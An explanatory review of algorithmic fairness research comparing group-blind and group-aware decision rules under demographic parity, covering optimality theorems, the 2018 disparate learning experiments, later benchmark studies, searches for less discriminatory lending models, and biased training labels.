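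η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2) × w(x)

Zeng and colleagues derived this explicit version in 2024, with t chosen as before. In Menon and Williamson's notation, the decision is yes when η(x) − c − λ[P(a|x) − c̄] is positive. The two forms give the same decisions if c = 1/2, c̄ = p_a and λ = t/(2p_a·p_b).

The threshold now depends on the individual's features. It stays at 1/2 for someone whose probability of belonging to group a, given their features, is p_a. It rises as the features make membership in group a more likely, and falls as they make membership in group b more likely. If the features fully determine group membership, P(a|x) is 1 or 0, and the formula again gives one constant threshold per group.

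In the address example with 80% encoding, t is about 0.49. As far as a blind employer can tell, the applicant in the west who scored 60 has an 85% chance of being qualified and an 88% chance of belonging to group a. The threshold is then 87%, so the employer rejects the applicant. The applicant in the east who scored 48 has a 19.1% chance of being qualified and an 18% chance of belonging to group a. The threshold is then 18.9%, so the employer hires the applicant.

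The formula also shows why the score alone was useless. Group a makes up 71% of the qualified applicants and 38% of the unqualified ones. Without addresses, the best guess at a person's group therefore rises linearly with the best guess at their qualification, so any adjustment against people who look like group a is also an adjustment against people who look qualified. Menon and Williamson prove that the loss from requiring parity depends on this kind of alignment between the two guesses. The loss is the average distance between η(x) and c over the people whose decisions change, and it is small if those who look most like group a are not also those who look most qualified.

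They suggest building the rule directly by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining the two with the formula. On a German credit dataset, with age over 25 as the protected characteristic, this approach was generally competitive with that of Zafar and colleagues and made fewer errors at the stricter fairness levels. It also makes clear that the blind rule works partly by guessing which group each person belongs to.

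Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the rule to any number of groups and outcomes. An employer might assign each applicant to one of three jobs, for instance. Each job i then gets a score for each applicant, equal to the probability that i is the right job plus a correction:

score_i(x) = η_i(x) + Σ_z λ_{i,z} × [1 − P(z|x)/p_z]

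The applicant gets the job with the highest score. If group a is over-represented in job i, a positive λ_{i,a} lowers that job's score for applicants whose features suggest they belong to group a. Like Alabdulmohsin's result for group thresholds, their theorem covers data with only a few yes-or-no features.

### Proofs of the 2018 conjecture

Lipton and colleagues found evidence in simulations and real datasets that DLPs rely on implicit estimates of group membership. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) treats this as a conjecture. It credits the proof for classification to *Fair Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023). Gaucher and colleagues characterised the best blind classifier under exactly equal selection rates, and found that its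 threshold depends on the probabilities that a person belongs to each group. Menon and Williamson had earlier solved a version of this problem with a penalty on disparity.

Divol and Gaucher then extended the result to regression, which predicts a number, such as a salary. Parity here requires the whole distribution of predicted salaries to be the same in both groups. They prove that, under mild conditions, exactly one blind prediction function is best. It uses a person's features only to calculate the ordinary blind prediction, η(x), and a quantity proportional to w(x). Two people with the same ordinary prediction can therefore receive different final predictions because one person's features look more like those of group a.

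The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. In effect, the best rule pairs people who look like members of one group with people who look like members of the other, and gives both the same prediction. The prediction moves further for the person whose features point more strongly to a group. Suppose the ordinary predictions for a pair are $60,000 and $40,000, and the first person's features are three times as revealing as the second's. Both then get a prediction of $45,000, which is $15,000 lower for the first person and $5,000 higher for the second.

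Divol and Gaucher also prove that no blind prediction function can achieve parity and keep everyone in their original order within each group. This assumes that the ordinary predictions differ between the groups and that no set of features rules out either group. The argument runs as follows:

- If a function kept the order within a group, each adjusted prediction in that group would correspond to one original prediction.
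- Any set of features can occur in both groups, and a blind function treats it identically in both. The conversion from adjusted back to original predictions would therefore have to be the same in both groups.
- Under parity, the adjusted predictions have the same distribution in the two groups. Converting them back in the same way would give the originals the same distribution too, so there would have been no disparity to remove.

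In classification the result is weaker, because a yes-or-no decision leaves less room for the order to change. Under the same assumption about features, an employer that switches from the ordinary blind rule to the best blind rule with equal hiring rates must do one of three things. It only adds hires, only removes them, or rejects someone it would have hired while hiring a member of the same group it would have rejected. With the test score alone, the employer only removes hires, and no one can envy a successful member of their own group. With partly informative addresses, the third outcome occurs.

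Group-aware rules can also be easier to adjust than blind ones when the costs of error change. Gaucher and colleagues show that when a rule may use the group, one can calculate a single fair score for each person, and a cut-off of 1/2 on that score gives the most accurate decisions possible with equal selection rates. For other costs of error, the same score works with a different cut-off, c. Divol and Gaucher find that this is true of blind rules only if the sets of people selected are nested, meaning that anyone rejected at one c is also rejected at every higher c. They construct problems in which the sets are not nested. In such a case, an employer would have to work out a new rule each time the costs changed, and some applicants who had been rejected would be hired when the employer became stricter.

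### Guessing the group and acting on the guess

An employer might instead guess each applicant's group and apply the group-aware rule as if the guess were correct. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) find in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that such plug-in methods generally fail to achieve parity. In the address example with 80% encoding, the employer would guess group b for everyone in the east and group a for everyone in the west. Applying the group-aware cut-offs of 49.2 in the east and 57.7 in the west hires 36% of group a and 28% of group b. A gap of about 7 points remains because the wrong guesses give some members of group a the easier cut-off and some members of group b the harder one. The optimal blind rule allows for these mistakes by setting its cut-offs further apart.

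Generali Lince and colleagues also treat the blind and aware settings as one problem, since a group-aware rule is a blind rule whose features include the group. Their method handles partial parity in both settings, and how the remaining disparity is measured affects who bears the adjustment. A penalty based on how far predictions would have to move to match spreads a smooth compromise over the whole population. A penalty based on how many people receive unmatched predictions enforces parity for some individuals and leaves other people's predictions unchanged.

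Unreliable information about the group falls between the two settings. If applicants stated their own group and 90% of each group answered correctly, with the errors unrelated to anything else, the employer could treat the answer as one more feature. The best rule would then be the one in the 90% row of the address table, which is 79.5% accurate.

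## What did the 2018 experiments on hiring, admissions and public data find?

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton and colleagues tested Zafar and colleagues' covariance method on synthetic hiring records, real university applications and five public datasets. The method usually narrowed the gap in selection rates, but partly by favoring people with features unrelated to merit. Group-specific thresholds generally gave more equal rates at the same accuracy. The size of their advantage is harder to judge because the researchers tested only one DLP, which seems to have worked badly on some of the data.

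### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues generated 2,000 past applicants, about half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience. Someone with 10.2 years had an even chance of getting the job, and each further year multiplied the odds by about 12. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the group with more experience, which contradicts the text and looks like a slip.)

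In the hiring experiment, two classifiers were trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest. Both could use experience and hair length, but not sex.

- The ordinary classifier relied on experience and matched past decisions 96% of the time. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's was 26%. The formulas imply that it hired about 14% of women and 52% of men.
- The DLP raised the ratio to 105%, so it hired women slightly more often than men. Its accuracy was 74%.

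Hair length was the only input that could separate women from equally experienced men, so the DLP gave it a lot of weight. Its decision boundary was a diagonal line, so longer hair could make up for less experience. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and several long-haired men were hired despite having too little experience.

Equalizing hiring rates would have reduced accuracy under any rule. Lipton and colleagues didn't report a result for separate group thresholds on these data, but their formulas imply that such thresholds would have been about 80% accurate at equal rates. So of the 22 points of accuracy that the DLP lost, roughly 16 resulted from equalizing the rates and the other 6 from using hair length to do it.

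Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that few employers would record hair length. The example shows what a DLP can do when the best clue to a person's group is irrelevant to the job, but not how often that happens.

### Graduate admissions

The second experiment used records from about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university, collected over 11 years. The records included test scores, country of origin, areas of interest and gender. The outcome was whether faculty reviewers had rated the applicant "above the bar".

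Men and women had been admitted at rates within 1% of each other, so there was no disparity to correct. Lipton and colleagues created one by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. (The printed formula would change three-quarters of them, but the text and the figure both give 25%, so the formula is probably wrong.) They trained on half of the altered records and tested on the other half.

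The other features gave only a weak indication of gender. A model that predicted gender from them had an AUC of 0.59, which means it would rate a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The DLP changed few decisions, mostly for applicants close to the decision boundary. It newly rejected 43 people, 38 men and 5 women. All five women had features more typical of male applicants. Many of those it newly admitted were men with features more typical of women.

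Five women out of some 4,500 test applicants is a small number, but it shows that a DLP can harm members of the group it is meant to help. Zafar and colleagues had proposed a variant that prevents specified people from losing a positive decision they would otherwise have received. They applied it to the advantaged group and found that it lowered accuracy for the same ratio of selection rates. A version protecting women might have spared some of these five, but the constraint covers only people in the training data, so it guarantees nothing for new applicants.

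Group thresholds had a small advantage at the same accuracy and a much larger one in range:

| Rule | Women's selection rate as a share of men's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 71.4% | not reported |
| DLP at its strictest | 77.6% | reference level |
| Group thresholds | 78.3% | same as the DLP |
| Group thresholds | about 100% | less than 1 point below the DLP |

The difference between 77.6% and 78.3% comes from a single split of the data, and another split might well reverse it. The last row is more important because thresholds could reach parity while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy, whereas the DLP could not get beyond 77.6% at any setting.

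The DLP did not reach parity because it constrains only the covariance between gender and signed distance from the decision boundary. Zero covariance means that men and women have the same average signed distance, which doesn't guarantee that equal shares of them are on the favourable side. Suppose three men have signed distances of 1, 1 and −2, and three women have −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are zero, but two of the men pass and only one of the women does.

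*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, considers how a DLP would affect applicants' choices. It describes a process that equalises admission rates by favouring subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning is then disadvantaged because few women did so before her. Applicants also have a reason to keep to the existing pattern, so the process could entrench the imbalance behind the original disparity.

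### Five public datasets

The university's records are private, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on public data, this time without altering any labels. In the table below, "ratio" is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's. The column for always predicting "no" is calculated from the outcome rates in the paper.

| Dataset and prediction | Protected group | Accuracy of always predicting no | Ordinary classifier: accuracy, ratio | DLP: accuracy, ratio | Ratio with group thresholds at the DLP's accuracy |
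|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: earns over $50,000 | Women | 76% | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing: subscribes to a bank's offer | Married people | 88% | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit: defaults on a card | Women | 78% | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee: leaves the job | Married people | 84% | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer: cancels the service | Married people | 73% | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100.2% |

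(The headings for the two groups' outcome rates appear to be swapped in the original. The paper's own ratios only work if the lower rate belongs to the protected group, and the counts that Zafar and colleagues give for the income data agree.)

Thresholds did clearly better on four of the five datasets. The paper's claim that they offer a "strictly larger" ratio at a given accuracy isn't true of Marketing, where the DLP reached 102% and thresholds 100.3%. This is effectively a tie, since a ratio above 100% is no closer to parity than one slightly below it. The McAuley Lab's published code for these datasets stops adjusting the thresholds once the ratio reaches 100%, so the thresholds' ratio could not have gone much higher.

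The paper also names Credit as the exception where the DLP lowered the ratio, but the DLP lowered it on Income too, from 31% to 29%. The Income result is suspicious. Zafar and colleagues had tested their method on a larger version of the same census data, with 45,222 people instead of 32,561, and found that a covariance of zero went with a ratio of about 100% in training. The 2018 code also set the covariance limit at zero, yet the DLP's predictions hardly differed from the ordinary classifier's. One possible cause is that the code leaves the features on their original scales, mixing yes-or-no answers with large dollar amounts, which can stop a numerical optimiser from finding the best rule. Whatever the cause, the Income result probably reflects this run more than DLPs in general.

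The Credit row is even less informative. The DLP raised the share of women it predicted would default from 10% to 21%, and the share of men from 12% to 25%, which made it less accurate than a rule that predicts no defaults. Thresholds only had to match that accuracy. They could have been far more accurate, because closing a gap between 10% and 12% requires changing the prediction for about 1% of borrowers, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

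Credit is also an odd test of fairness, because a "yes" there is a prediction that the person will default. In the Employee and Customer data, it is a prediction that the person will leave. Women count as disadvantaged in the Credit data because the classifier predicts fewer defaults among them, so raising the ratio means labelling more women, or fewer men, as likely defaulters. The data can still test how well each method equalises two rates, but the change would probably not help the women.

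The Employee dataset is small. Only 735 of its 1,470 records were available for testing, and the classifiers made positive predictions for a few dozen people in each group. A handful of predictions could account for the DLP's improvement from 65% to 69%.

### Was it a fair contest?

The published code departs from the theory in some ways that favor the thresholds and others that favor the DLP. To find the best ratio at the DLP's accuracy, the code adjusts the thresholds step by step and checks accuracy against the true outcomes in the test data. This gives the thresholds an advantage, since a lender or employer wouldn't have those outcomes when deciding. The advantage is probably small on the larger datasets, because the order of the adjustments depends only on predicted probabilities.

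However, those probabilities come from a classifier that ignores the group. The optimal rule applies its thresholds to η(x,z), but the code applies them to an estimate of η(x). If the group carries extra information about the outcome, a score that included it could do even better. The paper's "optimal threshold" column therefore only approximates the theorem's optimum.

When the same code changes labels, it does so before splitting the records into training and test sets. If the admissions experiment worked the same way, its accuracy figures measure agreement with the artificially biased decisions. Admitting a woman whom the faculty had admitted, but whose label had been changed, would then have counted as a mistake.

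Lipton and colleagues say they only wanted to show that group thresholds can reach an upper bound on the performance of any DLP, not to beat the method of Zafar and colleagues. The bound follows from the theorem and doesn't need experiments. Experiments can measure how far a DLP falls short of the bound, but the result depends heavily on which DLP is tested. A better optimiser or a more flexible model might have come much closer.

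The conference's anonymous reviewers raised some of these points. One thought that the theory followed almost directly from the work of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and that the experiments were unsurprising. The same reviewer asked when the size of the shortfall would matter. If the law never treats DLPs more leniently than group thresholds, there is little reason to use a DLP. If it sometimes does, a DLP may be the best option available in those cases, however far it falls short of the prohibited group thresholds.

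Another reviewer wanted a comparison with decoupled classifiers, the separate models for each group that Dwork and colleagues had proposed. The published paper cites that work but doesn't test it. This reviewer also asked when results proved for known probabilities would carry over to classifiers learned from data. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors promised revisions, explaining that DLPs had become a standard approach and few people had examined their drawbacks. Two of the three reviewers complained that the paper didn't answer the question in its title. One suggested changing the title if the authors couldn't answer it more directly, but they kept it.

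### Later comparisons

In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether blind neural networks infer the group. They used photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". For each of 72 pairs of attributes, they trained networks to predict one attribute while equalising the rate of positive predictions across the other, the protected attribute, using 12 strengths of fairness penalty. They then tried to recover the protected attribute from each network's last internal layer.

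In 71 of the 72 pairs, the protected attribute was easier to recover when the penalty was stronger, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict who was labelled "attractive", with sex as the protected attribute, a simple classifier could recover sex with up to 98% accuracy. This is much better evidence than the hair example that blind training can produce a group-aware rule, because nobody designed the photographs to show this.

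Lohaus and colleagues also built a network that explicitly predicts sex from the photograph and uses that prediction to adjust its output. At each level of disparity, it was about as accurate as the 2018 thresholds, which require the person's sex as an input. The network trained with a penalty was similarly accurate at the disparity levels it reached, but it never reduced the disparity much below 10 percentage points. Photographs come close to fully encoding the group, so a rule that isn't given the group loses little accuracy. The admissions data were close to the opposite case, since their features predicted the group with an AUC of 0.59.

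In the largest comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census and medical data. They measured fairness by equal true and false positive rates across groups, not equal selection rates. On each of the main census tasks, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They picked the model that was most accurate when free of any fairness constraint, then gave each racial group its own threshold on that model's score. This matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of disparity.

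Cruz and Hardt avoided two weaknesses of earlier comparisons between fairness methods. The methods often start from different underlying models, so one can look better simply because its model predicts better. Cruz and Hardt therefore undid each method's fairness adjustment, a step they call unprocessing, by choosing new group thresholds for its score with accuracy as the only aim. The methods also produce different levels of disparity, which makes their accuracies hard to compare, so Cruz and Hardt calculated the best thresholds for every permitted level of disparity. They set the thresholds on one part of the data and measured the results on another, which the 2018 code did not do.

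Their study compares adjusting thresholds after training with adjusting the data or the training itself, so it bears on blindness only indirectly. It covers only tabular data, but it supports the 2018 paper's advice to first estimate probabilities as well as possible, then address fairness when making the decision.

Using the group may not improve the result if the method uses it badly. Zafar and colleagues originally compared their blind classifier with a penalised logistic regression that took the protected attribute as an input. The blind classifier did slightly better on the census data and slightly worse on the bank data. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) provides more direct evidence, because it applied the same correction to blind and aware models. The aware models were generally more accurate and had larger disparities before the correction.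 Afterwards, they usually had smaller disparities than the blind models, because the correction depends on knowing each person's group.

How much this matters varies enormously between datasets. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, compared the two kinds of rule when qualified people in both groups must have similar chances of a yes. In one simulation they could calculate the lowest possible error exactly:

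| Largest permitted gap between qualified people's chances | Lowest error, blind | Lowest error, aware |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 21.7% | 15.5% |
| 14 points | 23.5% | 15.7% |
| 8 points | 26.3% | 16.1% |

Reducing the permitted gap from 20 points to 8 lowers the aware rule's accuracy by 0.6 points and the blind rule's by 4.6. Hou and Zhang prove that the adjustment an aware rule needs stays bounded however small the permitted gap is, while the adjustment a blind rule needs can keep growing as the gap shrinks. Errors in estimating each person's group also worsen the blind rule's results, and their effect increases as the adjustment grows.

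On the Adult census data, however, they found almost no difference between the two kinds of rule. Both had an error of about 15% at every limit they tried, from 10 points down to 4. One reason is that even the strictest limit added only about 0.1 points of error. Another may be that the other census features reveal a lot about a person's sex. The version of the data that Lipton and colleagues used for their Income test left out sex but still recorded whether each person was a husband or a wife.

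## Can outcome gaps be narrowed without group-specific rules?

An employer can sometimes narrow a gap in hiring rates without a group-specific rule by changing the features, the outcome to predict, or who applies, all of which the optimality theorems hold fixed. If the current model isn't the best possible for its inputs, a different model may also help. Each of these changes still requires some data on groups, if only to check whether the gap has narrowed.

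### Better information about applicants

Suppose 40% of each of two equally large groups would do a job well. In group a, 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people pass the employer's test. In group b, the test is no better than a coin toss, perhaps because few members read its language well. Someone from group a who passes has an 86% chance of being qualified, but anyone from group b has a 40% chance whether they pass or fail. The most accurate group-aware rule therefore hires 42% of group a and nobody from group b, and it misjudges 10% of group a and 40% of group b. To equalise the hiring rates with this test, the employer would have to hire members of group b at random.

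Now suppose the employer replaces the test with a work trial that is as informative in both groups as the test was in group a. If the employer hires everyone who passes, it selects 42% of each group, so the gap disappears. The error is 10% in each group, down from an average of 25%, and the employer doesn't need to know anyone's group.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, recommend looking for remedies of this kind before constraining a model. They divide each group's average error into three parts:

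- Noise is the Bayes error, which remains even under the best rule for the available features. More informative features reduce it.
- Bias is the error from a model whose form can't represent the best rule, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. A more flexible model reduces it.
- Variance is the error from training on one limited sample instead of another. More records reduce it.

If the groups differ only in noise, as with the coin-toss test, a designer can equalise error rates only by finding new information or making avoidable mistakes.

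Chen and colleagues tested this approach on the Adult census data, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) without sex as an input. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimate that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a difference of about 4 percentage points. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help, but they didn't test this.

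*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* points out that it is hard to tell in advance which remedy is worth pursuing, because nobody knows the Bayes error. Chen and colleagues' estimates of men's Bayes error on the income task, for example, were between 0.1% and 4% with one method and between 10% and 19% with another.

Chen and colleagues measure gaps in error, and better features can affect gaps in selection rates quite differently. In the original hiring case, suppose the employer adds a second, independent test that is as good as the first:

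| | One test | Two tests | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, group-aware rule | 13.5% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Error, group-blind rule | 14.8% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Gap in hiring rates, group-aware rule | 34.0 points | 31.3 points | 30 points |
| Gap in hiring rates, group-blind rule | 19.8 points | 25.0 points | 30 points |
| Gap in qualified people's chances, group-aware rule | 22.0 points | 9.9 points | 0 points |

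An employer who knew exactly who was qualified would hire 50% of group a and 20% of group b, so both rules approach a gap of 30 points as information improves. **Better information widens the gap in hiring rates under the group-blind rule.** Qualified people in group b still benefit, because their chance of being hired rises from 76% to 88% under the blind rule and from 62% to 82% under the aware one. Better features can remove a gap caused by poor measurement, but not one caused by different base rates.

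Lenders can also correct a feature they already use. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can disadvantage elderly applicants because it ignores differences in tax rates. A measure that accounted for untaxed income would assess them more accurately.

Some corrections use group data directly. Upstart, an online lending platform, includes the average income of a college's graduates in its credit model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of the law firm that monitored the company, describes how Upstart rescales this figure for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that those colleges have the same average as the rest. The model doesn't take an applicant's race as an input,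 but the racial make-up of the applicant's college affects the score.

### A different outcome to predict

Suppose 60% of each group could do the core of a job, but the employer counts people as qualified only if they also know a particular computer program. Five-sixths of the capable people in group a know it, compared with one-third in group b. The base rates are then 50% and 20%, as in the hiring case.

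An employer that teaches the program after hiring can predict core ability instead, and both base rates become 60%. Suppose a test measures core ability with the same averages and spread as the original test. The most accurate rule is then a single cut-off of 48, which hires 62% of each group, and knowing an applicant's group would not make the predictions more accurate.

The theorems apply to whichever outcome the employer chooses, so they can't show that the original choice was necessary. The new choice requires the employer to pay for the training. The old and new error rates also aren't comparable, because they are based on different definitions of a mistake.

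Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment. Relman Colfax found that a potential alternative model with smaller racial disparities was "essentially indistinguishable" from the existing one at predicting default alone. Whether the alternative performed worse therefore depended partly on whether early repayment should count.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have to justify their definition of performance, because a narrow enough definition could rule out every alternative. Conversely, someone could pick an outcome because the gap between groups is small, even though that outcome has little to do with the job. Group data can show how base rates differ under each definition, but not which definition the job requires.

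### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black and colleagues argue that developers can use this multiplicity to find a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), a model that performs as well as the current one but has a smaller gap in selection rates. The developer trains many slightly different models by changing the features, the training settings or the random numbers used in training, then keeps the one with the smallest gap among those that perform about equally well.

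This doesn't contradict the theorems, which start from the most accurate rule. In the hiring case, single cut-offs of 50 and 56.4 are both 84.1% accurate, but the higher one reduces the gap in hiring rates from 20.5 points to 17.7. The best single cut-off is 53.1, and no other is as accurate. The employer can narrow the gap without losing accuracy only if the model falls short of the best rule for its inputs or leaves ties at the threshold.

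The higher cut-off isn't clearly less discriminatory, though, because it lowers the ratio of hiring rates from 59% to 49% and rejects 36% of qualified applicants instead of 16%. Gillis and colleagues rule out such changes by requiring that neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate rises. They search all linear classifiers that meet this requirement for the one with the smallest gap between groups. Given enough computing time, their method can also prove that none of these classifiers has a smaller gap on the data, which would support a lender's claim that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

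They tested the method on 10,459 credit records released by the scoring company FICO. They compared applicants with little credit history to everyone else, because lenders use this split as a stand-in for protected groups. The gap is the difference between the groups' false negative rates, the share of good borrowers in each group whom the lender refuses.

| | Original, search data | Alternative, search data | Original, new data | Alternative, new data |
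|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Good borrowers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

Most of the reduction in the gap carried over to new data, but the alternative raised both error rates by about a percentage point. The gap shrank on new data in 15 of 18 tests across three datasets, but both error rates stayed at or below the original's in only two. In one test on a German dataset of only 1,000 borrowers, the share of defaulters approved rose from 34% to 62%.

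Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, define such an algorithm by how one can reasonably expect it to perform on new applicants, because good results on existing records aren't enough. A rule could memorise which past applicants repaid, approve exactly those people, and approve everyone in a second dataset. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but would be useless to a lender.

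They also tried a simpler search on the Adult data. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 variants. They then repeatedly drew 100 of these, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data, and compared that variant with the average of the 100 on another part. Utility here is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate.

| Model and what varied | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model really had the smallest gap |
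|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the decision tree's loss of utility. The random forests gained utility, but their gaps narrowed by a point or less. On the German data, no search reduced the gap significantly. Even a developer who searches in good faith will often reject a model that would have turned out to have a smaller gap, so Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

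### How much room is there?

Laufer and colleagues calculate the highest accuracy a rule can reach with no gap. In the hiring case, their formula gives a limit of 85%, slightly below the 85.2% accuracy of the best single cut-off. They think the limit is unlikely to help a firm defend its model, because real models are usually much less accurate than that.

However, the limit assumes a rule that can select people by their true outcomes. With only the test score, even the best group-aware rule with equal hiring rates is just 80.3% accurate. A model below the limit therefore has an equally accurate alternative mathematically, but that alternative may be impossible to build, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge.

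They also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But if the class probabilities are known, an efficient method can get as close to the best answer as desired. A firm can't easily excuse a large avoidable gap by saying that the perfect model is hard to find.

Lenders often accept a small loss of performance to narrow outcome gaps. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews, reports that some companies build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. At Upstart, the main dispute was over how much loss to accept. The company's monitor identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced disparities for black applicants, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished and rejected the monitor's standard for judging alternatives.

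Relman Colfax's third report on Upstart (2022) proposed accepting an alternative model if its average error fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's error. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models' errors on the same loans. Suppose the existing model's error is 100 on one set of loans and 120 on another, while the alternative's is 105 and 125. The alternative is worse by 5 on both sets, which is small compared with the difference of 20 between sets. Upstart's method is better at detecting such a difference, but Relman Colfax could reply that a real difference may still be too small to matter.

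The monitor tested this with models trained on several years of older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the original's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The monitor had used later loans to decide which features to remove, which weakens this evidence.

### A mild form of DLP

Choosing a model by its measured group gap is a disparate learning process (DLP), because the developer uses group membership to pick a group-blind rule. Black and colleagues note that companies have to collect or infer applicants' group membership to do this.

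The random search is a mild form of DLP, because it uses group data only to choose which of 100 ready-made models to keep. Gillis and colleagues' search is a full DLP, since it sets every weight in the model to minimise the gap. If the data included hair length, their search could use it, as happened in the 2018 hiring experiment. At Upstart, the monitor checked whether individual features served mainly as stand-ins for race or sex and found no evidence that they did, but it couldn't check the combinations of features that the model formed internally.

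The theorem about DLPs applies to both versions, so group thresholds with the same selection rates would be at least as accurate as either one. Suppose the blind employer in the hiring case lets accuracy fall by 2 points, to 83.2%. Raising the single cut-off to 57.7 narrows the gap from 19.8 points to 16.6. Group thresholds with the same accuracy narrow it to 10 points.

### Changing who applies

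An employer can also leave the rule alone and recruit more widely. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the employer hires everyone who scores at least 53.1, which is 42.5% of group a. An outreach campaign then doubles the number of applicants from group b:

| Qualified share of the new applicants | Hires from group b | Selection rate, group b | Gap in hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 227 | 22.7% | 19.8 points |
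| 20%, as before | 454 | 22.7% | 19.8 points |
| 50%, as in group a | 652 | 32.6% | 9.9 points |
| 10% | 388 | 19.4% | 23.1 points |

All three campaigns greatly increase the number of people hired from group b, provided there are enough jobs, but only the second narrows the gap in selection rates. The third widens it, although 161 more people from group b get jobs and no applicant faces a higher cut-off. Someone who judged the employer by selection rates alone would count the third campaign as a failure.

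Recruiters need group data to decide where to look and to measure the results, but not to decide on individual applicants. Lenders have used the same approach. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent fair lending developments* (2019), OneWest Bank settled allegations of discrimination by agreeing to spend more than $7 million on loan information and access in mostly minority neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. It also agreed to open a branch to serve those neighbourhoods and to make $100 million of home loans there. The loan commitment goes beyond outreach because it sets a target for lending.

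## Is the most accurate rule still the right one when labels or measurements are biased?

The accuracy figures so far assume that the employer's records correctly show who was qualified. A rule fitted to past records predicts what such records would show about a new applicant. If managers misjudged one group's work, the rule that best fits the records can be bad at finding people who would do the job well.

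### When good work goes unrecorded

Suppose half of each group is qualified and the test works equally well in both, so the best cut-off is 50 for everyone. The employer once took on trainees without using the test, and now learns from managers' appraisals of them. The appraisals are right for group a, but in group b managers marked some qualified trainees as unqualified, regardless of their test scores.

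If managers mislabel a share ν of group b's qualified members, a member whose probability of being qualified is η has only a (1 − ν)η probability of being labeled qualified, as Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* A rule fitted to the managers' appraisals therefore hires someone from group b only if η ≥ 1/[2(1 − ν)].

| Qualified members of b whom managers mislabel | Recorded share qualified | Fitted cut-off, b | Share of b hired | True error, b |
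|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50.0 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 52.6 | 44% | 16.6% |
| 40% | 30% | 58.0 | 31% | 22.9% |
| 60% | 20% | nobody hired | 0% | 50.0% |

In the last row, the recorded base rates are 50% and 20%, as in the hiring case, but the rule is much harsher than the cut-off of 56.9 found there. The managers overlooked 60% of the good workers in group b, so nobody in that group has more than a 40% chance of a good appraisal, however high their score. The most accurate rule for predicting these appraisals therefore predicts a bad one for everyone in group b, including all the good workers.

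Testing the rule on held-back appraisals would not expose the problem, because those appraisals contain the same mistakes. Refusing everyone in group b would appear to be right 80% of the time and the cut-off of 50 only 64% of the time, when the true figures are 50% for refusing everyone and 84% for the cut-off.

Small distortions can also accumulate. Sharma and Deshpande analyse data that pass through several biased stages, such as an appraisal, a summary of that appraisal and a dataset built from the summaries. If each stage loses 20% of the remaining positive labels in group b, the recorded probability after four stages is about 0.41η, and the rule again hires nobody from group b.

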